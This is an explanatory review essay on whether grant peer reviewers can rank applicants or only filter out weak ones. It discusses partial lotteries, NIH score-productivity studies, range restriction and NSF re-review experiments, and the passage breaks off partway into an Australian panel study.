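# Filtering versus ranking applicants: the evidence on picking winners among grant applicants and early-career researchers

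## Filtering and ranking: the two methods and the statistics behind them

Research funders nearly always have more applicants than they can fund. Most choose by peer review, in which a few experts in the field read and score each application, and often a panel then meets to discuss the scores. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, estimate that peer review allocates more than 95% of academic medical research funding.

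A funder can turn the scores into awards in two main ways. In rank-ordering, the funder puts all applications in order of merit and funds from the top until the money runs out. The score or rank at which awards stop is the funding line. In filter-then-fund, the funder rejects applications below a quality threshold and funds all that pass, or draws lots among them if money is short. Filtering followed by lots is one kind of partial lottery, in which reviewers decide some applications and chance decides among others. Several public and private funders now run partial lotteries.

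Reviewers who filter only need to recognise bad applications, while those who rank must also, for example, tell the 190th-best application from the 210th if there is money for 200.

### The claim that reviewers can filter but not rank

*External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) collected 48 studies that compared review decisions with some outside measure of merit, usually publications and citations. It concluded that peer review can separate poor proposals from better ones, "but not necessarily good from great". Guthrie and colleagues cite a similar view from Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall, two microbiologists who write about science funding. They think reviewers can usually identify the top 20 to 30 per cent of applications, but that identifying the top 10 per cent is "impossible without a crystal ball or time machine". If they are right, reviewers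 cannot reliably choose the best one application in ten, and a funder with money for only that many might as well filter out the weaker applications and choose among the rest by lottery.

Of the studies behind Gallo and Glisson's conclusion, 34 could compare funded applicants with unfunded ones, and 31 of those (91%) found at least some validity in peer review decisions. Another 14 covered only funded projects, and 10 of those (71%) found some validity. The four that found none were all unusual in some way. Two divided citations by dollars spent, which can hide a correlation, one ignored the poorer-scoring projects, and one had a sample of 40.

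But the number of studies that found a difference is weak evidence of how large the differences were. The median sample was 828, which is large enough for a correlation of just 0.07 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Gallo and Glisson acknowledge that many of the differences were small, and that in several studies the validity disappeared once the researchers left out the poorer applicants or projects. Funded applicants may also do better later because the grant bought them time and equipment, so comparing them with unfunded applicants mixes the reviewers' foresight with the effect of the grant.

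Guthrie and colleagues, who reviewed 105 papers, sound harsher. They call peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance", but I don't think the two reviews disagree.

'Some validity in most studies' and 'a weak predictor' could both describe a correlation of 0.2. Calculating how useful that correlation is to a funder requires a few definitions.

### Four outcomes, and what drives them

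A decision to fund or reject an applicant can turn out in four ways. The funder may back an applicant who succeeds (a true positive) or one who does not (a false positive). It may reject an applicant who would have failed even with the money (a true negative) or one who would have succeeded with it (a false negative). The base rate is the share of all applicants who would succeed if funded, which is also the success rate a funder would expect from choosing at random.

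All of this depends on what counts as success. When Gallo and Glisson reanalysed 227 biomedical awards of about $1 million each, they counted a project as a failure if it had produced no publications by the time the grant closed, and a third of the projects failed. Reviewers had scored the failures only slightly worse, with a median of 1.9 against 1.7 for the productive projects, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). False negatives are harder to count because nobody can observe what rejected applicants would have done with the grant. Researchers can track what they did next, but some found money elsewhere and others gave up.

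The error rates depend most on two properties of the scores, reliability and predictive validity. Reliability is how closely different reviewers or panels agree about the same application. Predictive validity is how well the scores predict later results. Researchers usually report both as correlations, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

Individual reviewers do not agree much. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) reports that the correlation between two reviewers of the same proposal is often 0.2 to 0.4, across American and European funders. Averaging several reviewers' scores increases reliability. If one reviewer has reliability R, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of J reviewers as J·R/(1 + (J−1)·R). *When zero may not be zero* (Erosheva, Martinková and Lee, 2021) estimated R at 0.34 for a sample of 2,076 applications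 to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives a reliability of 0.61 for the average of three reviewers.

Low reliability limits validity, because a score that depends mostly on who read the application cannot closely track anything else. In the standard measurement model, the correlation between a score and any later result cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. That limit is about 0.78 for the three NIH reviewers and 0.58 for one of them. High reliability does not guarantee validity, since reviewers could agree perfectly about something that has no bearing on results.

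When success is yes-or-no, researchers often report the AUC (area under the curve) instead of a correlation. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

### A model of noisy review

Suppose each applicant has a true quality and a score, both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the correlation between them is r. The score then equals r × quality + √(1−r²) × noise, where the noise is an independent draw from the same bell curve.

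Take two applicants whose quality differs by d. The gap between their scores has mean r·d and standard deviation √(2(1−r²)), so the better applicant gets the higher score with probability

Φ(r·d / √(2(1−r²))),

where Φ(x) is the share of the bell curve that lies below x. With r = 0.5, reviewers place an applicant at the 90th percentile of quality above one at the 10th about 85% of the time. For the 95th percentile against the 85th they manage about 60%, which is not much better than a coin. With r = 0.2 the two figures are 64% and 53%.

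The model doesn't make reviewers less accurate near the top, even though its results look as if reviewers can tell poor applicants from better ones but not good from great. They struggle to separate the 95th percentile from the 85th because those two applicants are close together in quality. They do worse still in the middle, where applicants are closest together because quality follows a bell curve: at r = 0.5, reviewers order the 55th and 45th percentiles correctly only 54% of the time.

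The claim could mean only that similar applicants are hard to order, which is true of any noisy review and isn't an argument against ranking. A stronger reading is that scores lose their validity near the top, by more than the applicants' closeness explains. Gross and Bergstrom (2018), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, built this stronger reading into a model of grant-seeking. They linked quality and score through a Clayton copula, a joint distribution in which panels judge weak proposals accurately and strong ones noisily. They chose it to match a widely held belief about panels and set its one parameter "rather arbitrarily", so their model shows what would follow if the stronger reading were true but isn't evidence for it.

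### A thousand applicants

Suppose a funder has 1,000 applicants and money for 200 grants. In the model, only the 200 applicants with the highest true quality would succeed if funded. The table shows how many of those 200 each method would fund, on average.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots among all 1,000 | 40 | 40 |
| Reject the lower-scored half, draw lots among the other 500 | 63 | 49 |
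| Rank all 1,000, fund the top 200 | 87 | 57 |

Taylor and Russell (1939), in *The Relationship of Validity Coefficients to the Practical Effectiveness of Tests*, used the same method to produce tables for employers who chose staff by testing them. Their table for a base rate of 20% agrees with these figures to within rounding. They wanted to show that modest correlations are more useful than people thought, and the example supports them. Selection with a correlation of 0.5 yields more than twice as many successes as a pure lottery. (A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.75, and 0.2 to about 0.60.) But the correlation of 0.07 that a study of median size could detect would raise the number of successes from 40 to only about 46.

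Even at r = 0.5, more than half of the grants awarded by ranking (113 of 200) go to false positives, and another 113 applicants who would have succeeded are rejected. The false-negative rate is 57% as a share of the 200 would-be successes, or 14% as a share of the 800 rejected applicants. Authors differ in which rate they report, so a false-negative rate is hard to interpret without its denominator.

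Filtering also produces errors. Rejecting the lower-scored half before the lottery excludes about 44 of the 200 would-be successes at r = 0.5, and about 78 at r = 0.2. The lottery then excludes more of them, roughly 94 at r = 0.5, and a funder could avoid the lottery's losses only by funding all 500 applicants who passed the filter.

Filtering and ranking are also less distinct than they seem, since a filter turns into a ranking as the threshold rises. The number of successes increases with each rise in the threshold. At r = 0.5, by Taylor and Russell's table, drawing lots among the top 40% would find about 70 successes, drawing lots among the top 30% would find about 76, and funding the top 20% outright would find 87.

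Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, applied the same kind of model to real grant programmes. They defined the right winners as the applicants with the highest true quality, up to the number of awards, and calculated the errors that reviewer disagreement alone would cause. For the NIH applications of 2014–16, with about 2.8 reviewers each and 18% selected, about 40% of the selected applications would not belong among the best 18%, and about 9% of the rejected ones would. The true rates are probably higher, because the calculation assumes that reviewers' scores measure true quality apart from random error. Most of the mistakes fall close to the funding line, where applicants on either side are nearly equal in quality.

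### What could justify drawing lots

Noise in review scores does not by itself make a lottery better than ranking, though people often defend lotteries on that ground. Even at r = 0.2, where scores are mostly noise, ranking yields 57 successes, compared with 49 for filtering followed by a lottery. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) proves that if a funder knows how scores relate to quality, some fixed choice does at least as well, on average, as any lottery. This is because a lottery's expected result is an average over the fixed choices it might make, so it cannot exceed the expected result of the best one.

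Goldberg and colleagues nonetheless favour lotteries because they doubt that funders know how scores relate to quality. If reviewers cannot separate two applicants for one grant, a funder that simply picks one may pick the worse, whereas a coin toss gives the better applicant an even chance, whichever of the two that is. This offers some protection against the worst case, but the coin toss discards any information the scores did carry.

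Otherwise the case for lots has to rest on cost, bias, gaming or validity that falls near the top.

Cost may be the most promising of these. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) report in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* that the UK Metascience Unit, a government body that studies research funding, argues that lotteries spare panels from arbitrary arguments over applications near the funding line. But most of the cost comes from writing applications, which made up 74% of the total burden in UK research council figures cited by Guthrie and colleagues, while reviewing them made up 21%. Substantial savings therefore depend mainly on applicants putting in less work. Gross and Bergstrom expect that they would, because a lottery lowers the bar for entry and offers only a chance of a grant. The drawback is that a lottery funds less valuable projects on average. In their model,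 which they did not fit to data, the effort that researchers waste on proposals can rival the scientific value of everything the programme funds, especially when there are few awards.

The strongest evidence that Guthrie and colleagues found about the effectiveness of peer review was of a bias against innovative research. A lottery only partly remedies bias, because the reviewers who decide which applications enter the draw may still be biased. It also only partly prevents gaming. A reviewer who wants to sink a rival gains little by lowering a score by one point when it is well above the threshold, but a good deal when it is close. In the example, the last applicant to pass the filter has a 40% chance of a grant and the next one down has none. Using scores from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation, Goldberg and colleagues found that a one-point change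 in a single review could shift an applicant's chance of selection by more than 30 percentage points under existing lottery designs.

The remaining factor is validity near the top. If the strong reading of the claim is true, ranking the applicants who pass the filter gains the funder very little, and even a small reduction in cost or bias would make drawing lots the better choice. If validity near the top is zero, the two methods pick equally many successes. Drawing lots picks more only if reviewers get the order of the top applicants backwards.

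### Weak correlations among the funded

Many studies test the strong reading by checking whether the better-scored projects did better among those that were funded. They look only at funded projects partly because funders guard the data on rejected applications. This leads to range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when only a narrow band of applicants is observed. In the model, a correlation of 0.5 among all 1,000 applicants shrinks to about 0.26 among the 200 with the highest scores, and a correlation of 0.2 shrinks to about 0.1. Someone who found 0.1 among funded projects might well call the scores useless, although ranking by them would have yielded 57 successes, compared with 40 from a pure lottery.

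Agreement between reviewers shrinks in the same way. Erosheva and colleagues had scores for the full range of applications at the NIH and at the American Institute of Biological Sciences, which runs peer review for other funders. Over all applications, the reliability of a three-reviewer average was 0.61 and 0.64. When they kept only about the top 70% of applications, or fewer, the estimate fell to zero in both data sets. The reviewers and their scores hadn't changed, but the remaining applications differed much less in quality, so the differences between their scores were mostly noise. Erosheva and colleagues warn against reading such a zero as a sign that peer review is arbitrary, and note that others have raised the same concern about studies of predictive validity.

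However, range restriction alone does not establish that the scores are useful. A weak correlation among funded projects could arise if scores were modestly useful across the whole range, or if they failed to predict outcomes near the top. To distinguish between these explanations, a researcher needs outcomes for rejected applicants as well, or at least an estimate of how much range restriction should have reduced the correlation.

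### When a few results matter most

So far we have counted every success equally, but in many fields some successes are worth more than others. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that among companies funded by Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the top 0.5% account for more than two-thirds of the total market value. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a few extreme cases make up much of the total.

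Ranking has a larger advantage over filtering when the distribution of value has a heavy tail, meaning that a few applicants produce much of the total. Suppose the value of an applicant's work grows exponentially with quality, steeply enough that the best 1% of applicants produce about 37% of all value (a lognormal distribution whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 2). At r = 0.5, ranking then yields about 2.8 times the value of a pure lottery, while filtering followed by a lottery yields about 1.7 times. Counted in successes, the ratios were 2.2 and 1.6. The advantage grows because ranking funds the very best applicants more often. An applicant at the 99th percentile of quality has about a 64% chance of a grant under ranking and 36% under filtering followed by a lottery, even though such an applicant passes the filter nine times in ten.

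80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), a summary of that work by a careers-advice organisation, suggests that in a field like scientific research, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could mean several times the expected output. It advises employers in such fields to invest heavily in selection, on the condition that performance is at least partly predictable. A funder cannot rank applicants on results that nobody could have predicted, however large those results are. With heavy tails, most of the value also lies near the top of the range, where reviewers' judgement may fail.

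## NIH review scores and what the funded projects produced

Most of the evidence on reviewers' judgement of top-scoring applications comes from NIH, the world's largest funder of biomedical research. NIH keeps the review scores and requires scientists to acknowledge its grants in their papers, so researchers with access to the scores can compare them with what each project produced. They have only been able to do this for funded projects, and they disagree, sometimes over the same data, about whether the scores predict anything useful.

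### From application to percentile

The studies mostly concern the R01, NIH's main type of grant, which typically supports one project for up to five years. NIH assigns each application by topic to one of about 200 expert committees, called study sections. At least three reviewers read the application before the meeting and score it from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), according to *Scoring and Summary Statements*, a guide from NIH's neurology institute (NINDS). The committee then discusses roughly the better-scored half of its applications. Every eligible member scores each discussed application, and NIH averages those scores and multiplies by 10 to get a final score between 10 and 90, according to *Scoring System and Procedure* (2014). Applications that aren't discussed get no final score.

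NIH then converts the final score into a percentile, the percentage of applications from the same study section's last three meetings that scored as well or better. So an application at the 5th percentile is in the top 5%.

NIH's institutes, most of which cover a group of diseases or an organ system, award its grants. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, followed 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008. The institutes funded 17.4% of them, including about 95% of those in the top 10 percentiles but only 57% of those between the 15th and the 20th. About 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded if the institutes had strictly followed the scores. So in those years NIH mostly funded applications in order of their scores.

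NIH has since loosened the link between scores and awards. According to FASEB, a federation of American biology societies, about half of NIH's institutes used to have a fixed funding line, which NIH calls a payline. NIH no longer allows paylines, and institute directors now weigh scores together with factors such as career stage and geographic balance (NIH, 2026). In August 2026 the agency proposed sorting applications into three categories: "Most Competitive" for the top 25%, "Competitive" for the next 25%, and "Not Discussed". It took comments until October (NIH, *Your Feedback Wanted on Proposed Changes to Reporting Peer Review Outcomes*, 2026).

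### Better percentiles, more citations

In the largest study, *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) examined 137,215 R01 grants from 1980 to 2008. They counted the papers that credited each grant within five years, the citations to those papers up to 2013, and the patents that drew on the work. They excluded rejected applications so that the effect of funding would not be mistaken for reviewers' ability to predict which projects would succeed.

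A link between percentile and output could still have other causes. Older grants have had longer to collect citations, some fields cite more than others, and famous applicants may attract both good scores and citations. Li and Agha therefore added controls in steps. The table shows how much lower output was for grants whose percentile was one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse.

| What Li and Agha held constant | Fewer publications | Fewer citations |
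|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.6% | 18.6% |
| Study section, year and institute | 8.8% | 19.6% |
| Also the applicant's publication record | 7.4% | 15.2% |
| Also career stage, past grants, institution and demographics | 7.3% | 14.8% |

The last row compares applicants whose CVs look nearly the same, which suggests that reviewers learn something from an application that isn't in a CV. The estimates barely change between the last two rows, so prestige or skill at writing proposals is less likely to explain them. With the same controls, a percentile score one standard deviation worse was also associated with 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%.

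Pierre Azoulay, an MIT economist who was not involved in the study, told Williams that "the NIH is doing a pretty good job" (*Study: Peer Review Predicts Success*, 2015).

Li and Agha also found that percentiles predicted output most strongly among the best-scored grants. If reviewers could filter but not rank, percentiles would not predict output within that group. Grants with percentiles near 0 each produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers than grants near the 10th percentile, which is as many such papers as the average grant produced. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004.

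Some of this steepness comes from the percentile scale. On a bell curve, the 1st and 10th percentiles are more than three times as far apart as the 20th and 30th. So the result doesn't establish that reviewers are better at telling top applications apart than weaker ones, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that they can't tell top applications apart at all.

After accounting for applicants' records, Li and Agha found no relation between a grant's percentile and how many of its papers fell in the least-cited 20%. This looks like the reverse of the usual claim about peer review, but the data exclude most of the weak applications because study sections had already turned them away.

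### One per cent of the variance

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They objected that Li and Agha had included many grants whose percentiles would give them no chance of funding today. Funding lines seldom go beyond the 20th percentile, and at some institutes they had hovered around the 10th. They therefore kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better and tested how well the percentile predicted productivity among them.

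Percentile scores predicted the productivity of funded grants poorly. The squared correlation between percentile and citations was 0.0078, which makes the correlation about 0.09. A random forest, a machine-learning method that can detect nonlinear relationships, attributed only about 1% of the variation in productivity to the percentile. When Fang and colleagues split the grants into a more-cited and a less-cited half, using the percentile to predict which half a grant was in gave an AUC of 0.54. Among grants with a percentile of 0, the best score, 17% (334 of 1,987) produced no citations, which is the false-positive rate for that group if success means at least one citation.

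They also imagine a funder that can afford only half of these grants and chooses by percentile. They say a grant from the more-cited half would then have a 58% chance of an award. Even that looks too high, because the two halves had average percentiles of 9.2 and 9.9, which imply a chance nearer 53% if the funder supports exactly half.

Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can identify extremely strong applications, since grants at the 2nd percentile or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. But they argue that reviewers cannot rank applications between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, where most funding decisions fall. They recommend that reviewers only identify the top 20%, and that NIH then choose within that group by lottery or according to its own priorities. NIH now does something close to the second option. *Research Funding* (2016), an essay by Fang and Casadevall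 that argues for a lottery, describes prediction within the top 20% as "scarcely superior to what would be achieved by random chance".

### How the same data support both conclusions

The two teams largely agree about the slope. Fang and colleagues' fitted line falls by 9.6 citations per percentile point, so a grant at the 5th percentile would on average receive 96 more citations than one at the 15th. That is about a third of the average of 291 citations per grant in Li and Agha's data. But the standard deviation in those data was 574 and the median only 116, because a few grants received thousands of citations and many received very few. Individual grants vary so much that a difference of 96 in the average is hardly visible.

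Li and Agha describe how average output changes with the percentile, while Fang and colleagues describe how well the percentile predicts a single grant's output. A funder that makes thousands of awards should care mainly about the average. If the fitted line is right, funding the better-scored half of these grants instead of a random half would have raised citations by roughly 45 per grant, or 15%. Fang and colleagues' 1% figure is more relevant to an applicant who just missed funding at the 14th percentile.

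With 102,740 grants, even a correlation of 0.006 would be statistically significant, so Li and Agha's tiny p-values are very little help in judging whether the scores are useful. But the evidence that reviewers can't order the 3rd to 20th percentiles is weak too. Fang and colleagues looked for percentiles whose grants earned significantly more citations than those at every worse percentile, including the next one. On their own fitted line, neighbouring percentiles differ by about 10 citations. With about 4,900 grants at each percentile, the standard error of that difference is about 12, so their test would probably miss a steady decline across the whole band. The AUC of 0.54 is better evidence for their view, although it covers the whole range from 0 to 20.

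Fang and colleagues also argue that even the weak correlation may be partly spurious. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while funding cutoffs got stricter, so later grants tend to have both better percentiles and more citations. Li and Agha addressed most of this problem by comparing only grants from the same study section and year. The drop in citations stayed at about 19%, though the drop in publications shrank from 14.6% to 8.8%.

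In *What does peer review know?*, a literature review he updates regularly, Clancy suggests that the findings disagree because Fang and colleagues modelled raw citation counts, which a few very highly cited papers can dominate, while Li and Agha's method works in proportions. He prefers the latter for data this skewed, but thinks both analyses show that scores are "not super informative". His explanation can account for some of the low correlation but not for the AUC, which depends only on whether a grant was above or below the median and so would be the same on any scale.

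Range restriction matters more. A sample that stops at the 20th percentile leaves out four-fifths of the applications. In the model of noisy review described earlier, a correlation of 0.09 among the top fifth corresponds to about 0.19 among all applicants. So scores that were modestly useful over the whole range would be expected to explain only about 1% of the variance among the best applications, though these data can't confirm that the scores are modestly useful over that range.

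### The heart, lung and blood institute

Studies of grants from one part of NIH, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), mostly found a weaker link between review scores and what the projects produced than Li and Agha did. Danthi and colleagues (2014) studied 1,492 of its cardiovascular R01 grants and found that no citation measure rose or fell steadily with percentile, according to Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, a study of rejected conference papers that also surveys the research on grants. Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014), in *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact*, repeated the analysis, adjusting for each applicant's earlier output and for the field, type and year of each article, and still found no association.

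Small samples are unlikely to explain this, because an analysis of 1,492 grants would detect a true correlation of 0.09 about nine times in ten.

Lauer and colleagues (2015), in *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, enlarged the sample to 6,873 grants from 1980 to 2011. They counted top-decile articles, those with more citations than 90% of articles of the same type, topic and year. This removes much of the noise in raw citation counts, which mix old papers with new ones and large fields with small. Grants with better percentiles produced somewhat more top-decile articles, but the percentile predicted which grants would produce one barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.53).

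Of the 62,468 articles from these grants, 22% were in the top decile, more than twice the 10% expected of ordinary articles. This fits the view that study sections pick a good group of applications but struggle to rank them. It isn't proof, since the grant money may have helped the scientists do better work.

Lauer and colleagues also found that grants with better percentiles had bigger budgets, and that the association between percentile and top-decile articles disappeared when they counted articles per million dollars. They think findings about NIH scores conflict largely because the studies asked different questions. Return per dollar matters to a funder with a fixed sum to spend, but a grant's budget partly depends on its score. Lindner and Nakamura found that institutes cut requested budgets more deeply when percentiles were worse. If the first dollars of a grant produce more than the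 last, those cuts raise the output per dollar of the worse-scored grants.

### The stimulus money of 2009

In February 2009 the US Congress passed an economic stimulus act that gave NIH $10.4 billion to spend within two years. Institutes used part of the money to support applications that had already been reviewed but not funded. This was something like a natural experiment, because outside events had moved the funding cutoff without any new judgment of the applications.

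NHLBI planned to fund applications between the 15th and 25th percentiles. Danthi and colleagues (2015) later compared 165 R01 grants that the institute would otherwise have rejected with 458 that had met the usual funding cutoff. According to Wang, the worse-scored grants were shorter and smaller, and their citation impact per million dollars did not differ significantly from that of the others.

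Wang points out that this result does not establish that the two groups separated by NHLBI's funding line were equal. By a rough calculation, a comparison of 165 grants with 458 has an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, and it will often miss smaller differences. If the two groups were about 12 percentile points apart, the line that Fang and colleagues fitted would predict a gap of about 115 citations per grant, or a fifth of a standard deviation, which the comparison could easily have missed.

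The institute also chose selectively among applications that scored below the funding line. It wanted those "capable of making significant advances with a two-year grant", and such projects may well publish more per dollar than others with the same percentile.

Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, ran a similar comparison across the whole agency, which had made about 4,500 awards to applications of this kind, and got a different result. Per dollar, publications from the stimulus projects had 13.8% less impact than those from projects NIH had funded in the normal way. The normal projects were also 2.2 percentage points more likely to produce an article in the top 5% by citations. Both comparisons adjusted for dollars, so the heart institute's smaller number of grants is a plausible reason its comparison found no difference.

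The stimulus projects were no more likely than the others to produce no publications, so here too the better-scored applications led to more hits but not fewer failures. Park and colleagues found that the differences almost vanished once they controlled for observable features such as team size, recent grant funding and the institution's record of winning awards. A formula using such features might have picked the better projects nearly as well as the panels did. Li and Agha's results suggest otherwise, since their percentiles still predicted output after similar controls, though these did not include team size.

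### The case against testing scores on funded grants

Lindner and Nakamura think none of these correlations is a valid test of peer review. They worked at the NIH centre that manages most of the agency's reviews, so they were defending their own employer, but their argument applies to Li and Agha's favourable findings as much as to the unfavourable ones.

They start from range restriction. In their sample, 97% of funded applications had percentiles of 30 or better. They cite a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed to select trainee pilots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with completing the training, but only 0.18 among the 13% of candidates with the best scores. (That is a bigger drop than the model of noisy review would produce, which is from 0.64 to about 0.34, so corrections based on the model are only approximate.)

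The few poorly scored applications that get funded are also unusual. Between the 25th and 30th percentiles the institutes funded about one application in six, and between the 35th and 40th fewer than one in 32. Programme staff read the applications and critiques and chose the ones they thought were promising. If they chose well, these grants will do better than their percentiles suggest, and the slope between percentile and outcome will look flatter than it is. Li and Agha found signs of this among the roughly 1% of grants with percentiles worse than 50, where citations rose as percentiles got worse.

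The institute often funds a different project from the one the reviewers scored. Staff negotiate with applicants, who may drop a weak experiment or fix a design, and the changes in budget and duration are larger for applications with worse percentiles. Lindner and Nakamura argue that these fixes make the original scores look worse than they are. Fang and colleagues argue that awards with worse percentiles start late and on reduced budgets, which would lower their output and make the scores look better than they are. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

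Lindner and Nakamura would accept a test in which NIH funded applications chosen at random from the whole range of scores. As of 2015 nobody had run one, and running one would mean giving full grants to applications that reviewers thought poor.

I would not go as far as they do. A correlation weakened by range restriction still gives a rough lower limit on validity, and Li and Agha found one despite several obstacles. But no correction can produce a false-negative rate, because these data contain no rejected applications except the stimulus grants, which came from just below the funding line. Li and Agha think it unlikely that NIH systematically turns away high-potential work, but they infer this from the slope among funded grants. NIH does most of its filtering before discussion, when it eliminates about half of all applications, and these studies don't test that stage.

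### Citations as a measure of success

Nearly every result so far depends on counting citations, and Lindner and Nakamura doubt that citations measure scientific impact at all. They argue that scientists cite papers that help them persuade readers, so striking positive results get far more citations than equally sound work that found little. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out not to be reproducible. If NIH reviewers gave a poor score to a flashy proposal with weak methods, and the project then produced highly cited papers that nobody could replicate, the reviewers' correct judgment would look like a mistake in these studies.

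There is some reason to think reviewers focus more on whether a study will work than on how often it will be cited. In *How Criterion Scores Predict the Overall Impact Score and Funding Outcomes*, Eblen, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed more than 123,700 R01 applications from 2010 to 2013, when reviewers scored five separate criteria. The score for "Approach", which covers the research plan and methods, was the main predictor of the overall score, ahead of the score for significance.

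Papers are also hard to match to grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, found that only about 40% of the papers R01 holders published during a grant credited that grant. Most of the others credited other NIH funding. About a fifth of the papers that did credit a grant came out more than a year after it ended, some too late to be included in a five-year count.

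Random errors like these pull a correlation towards zero, so the scores may predict good science better than they predict citations. Clancy doubts that this explains everything, because other studies that use citations find stronger relationships with the factors they test. But if reviewers and citing authors both favour well-known laboratories, the correlation will overstate how much reviewers know about quality. Li and Agha's controls for past record and institution should remove much of this bias, but they can't account for a reputation that doesn't show up on a CV. They would have preferred to link grants to patients' health and survival, but found it too difficult.

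### Risk-taking and renewal

A funder might accept low correlations if review still let the boldest projects through. Li and Agha found their results reassuring on this point because percentiles predicted the rarest hits best. Azoulay, who had welcomed their paper, later reached a less reassuring conclusion with Wesley Greenblatt.

An R01 holder whose grant is ending can compete to renew it. Azoulay and Greenblatt studied whether scientists who had taken more risks were less likely to get a renewal. They followed 103,164 rounds of funding between 1980 and 2015, 45% of which led to a renewal, and measured risk in four ways, using the papers from the round that was ending. The table compares the riskiest tenth of grants with the safest tenth, controlling for the investigator, the institution and the field.

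| Measure | What made a grant risky | Renewal rate of the riskiest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between its most-cited and least-cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later work cited one of its papers but ignored that paper's sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Topics new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
| Standing out | Topics that no comparable grant-holder was studying | 4.0 points lower |

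Novelty, measured by how recently a paper's combination of topics had first appeared anywhere, was associated with higher renewal rates, so reviewers don't seem to dislike new ideas as such. The penalty for risk was larger for investigators on their first R01 and smaller for members of the National Academy of Sciences.

Azoulay and Greenblatt stress that these are associations, and some have explanations other than a penalty for risk. A grant that produces one excellent paper and one that nobody cites counts as risky on the first measure, but a panel that declines to renew it may be reacting to the uncited paper. Scientists who change topic may not ask for a renewal, and the data don't distinguish those who never applied from those NIH turned down. But the sample contains only people who had already won an R01, so if reviewers also reject risky initial proposals, the full penalty is larger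 than the table shows.

Some penalty for risk could be sensible, since risky projects fail more often. To test whether the penalty was excessive, Azoulay and Greenblatt counted how often patents cited the papers that renewed grants produced in their new round. Riskier grants did better on all four measures, although the result for extreme outcomes reversed after controlling for the first round's productivity. We would expect riskier grants to do better if panels held risky work to a higher standard and funded only the best of it. But the evidence is limited because it compares the average renewed grant of each kind, and the grants that matter are those that narrowly won or lost renewal.

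These findings don't contradict Li and Agha's. Reviewers could be fairly good at spotting a likely hit among the applications they favour and still mark down scientists whose results vary widely. If they do, some of the applications NIH wrongly rejects would be risky projects that might have been the most successful.

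## What happens when several panels score the same proposals

A funder can have a second panel score the same proposals and count how many awards would change, which doesn't require any measure of success. This tests only reliability, but reliability limits how well scores can predict anything, and applicants would like to know whether another panel would have funded them.

### Two reviews of the same NSF proposals

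In the 1970s, critics in congressional hearings portrayed peer review at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) as an "old boy" system. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) describes how the National Academy of Sciences responded by turning to a group of sociologists. Three of them, Jonathan Cole, Stephen Cole and Gary Simon, took 150 proposals on which NSF had recently decided, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half of the 150. New reviewers then scored every proposal.

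Cole, Cole and Simon published the comparison in 1981. They ranked the 50 proposals in each field by the old scores and by the new ones, and found that about a quarter moved between the top and bottom halves. Random ranking would have moved half. They concluded that whether a proposal is funded depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and half on "the luck of the reviewer draw".

The old and new average scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.66. Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, objected that counting "reversals" only made those correlations look more dramatic. He was right about the arithmetic, since if scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 puts 28% of proposals in the top half of one set of scores and the bottom half of the other. The correlations are also about what ordinary disagreement between reviewers would produce. A table in Cicchetti (1993),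 *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, gives the reliability of a single reviewer in these data as 0.25 to 0.37, with about four reviewers per proposal. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts from those figures that the two averages would correlate at 0.64 to 0.68.

How many awards would change also depends on how many there are. With a correlation of 0.63 and money for half the proposals, a second panel would choose 72% of the first panel's winners. With money for one in five it would choose only 52%, although the reviewers are no worse. (A lottery would choose 20%.)

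The proposals may not have been typical. Boudreau says the unfunded ones were competitive applications near the funding line, which would make reversals more common than in a full pool. But Harnad cites the project's own report, which describes them as simply the latest proposals NSF had declined. He also points out that NSF's programme directors read the reviewers' comments before deciding, so a change in rank might not have changed the decision.

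### Redrawing the Australian panels

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, simulated a second panel because they didn't have a real one. They obtained the panel members' scores for 2,705 proposals that Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council considered in 2009. The council had 45 panels of 7 to 13 members and funded the 620 proposals (23%) whose average score was above a funding line.

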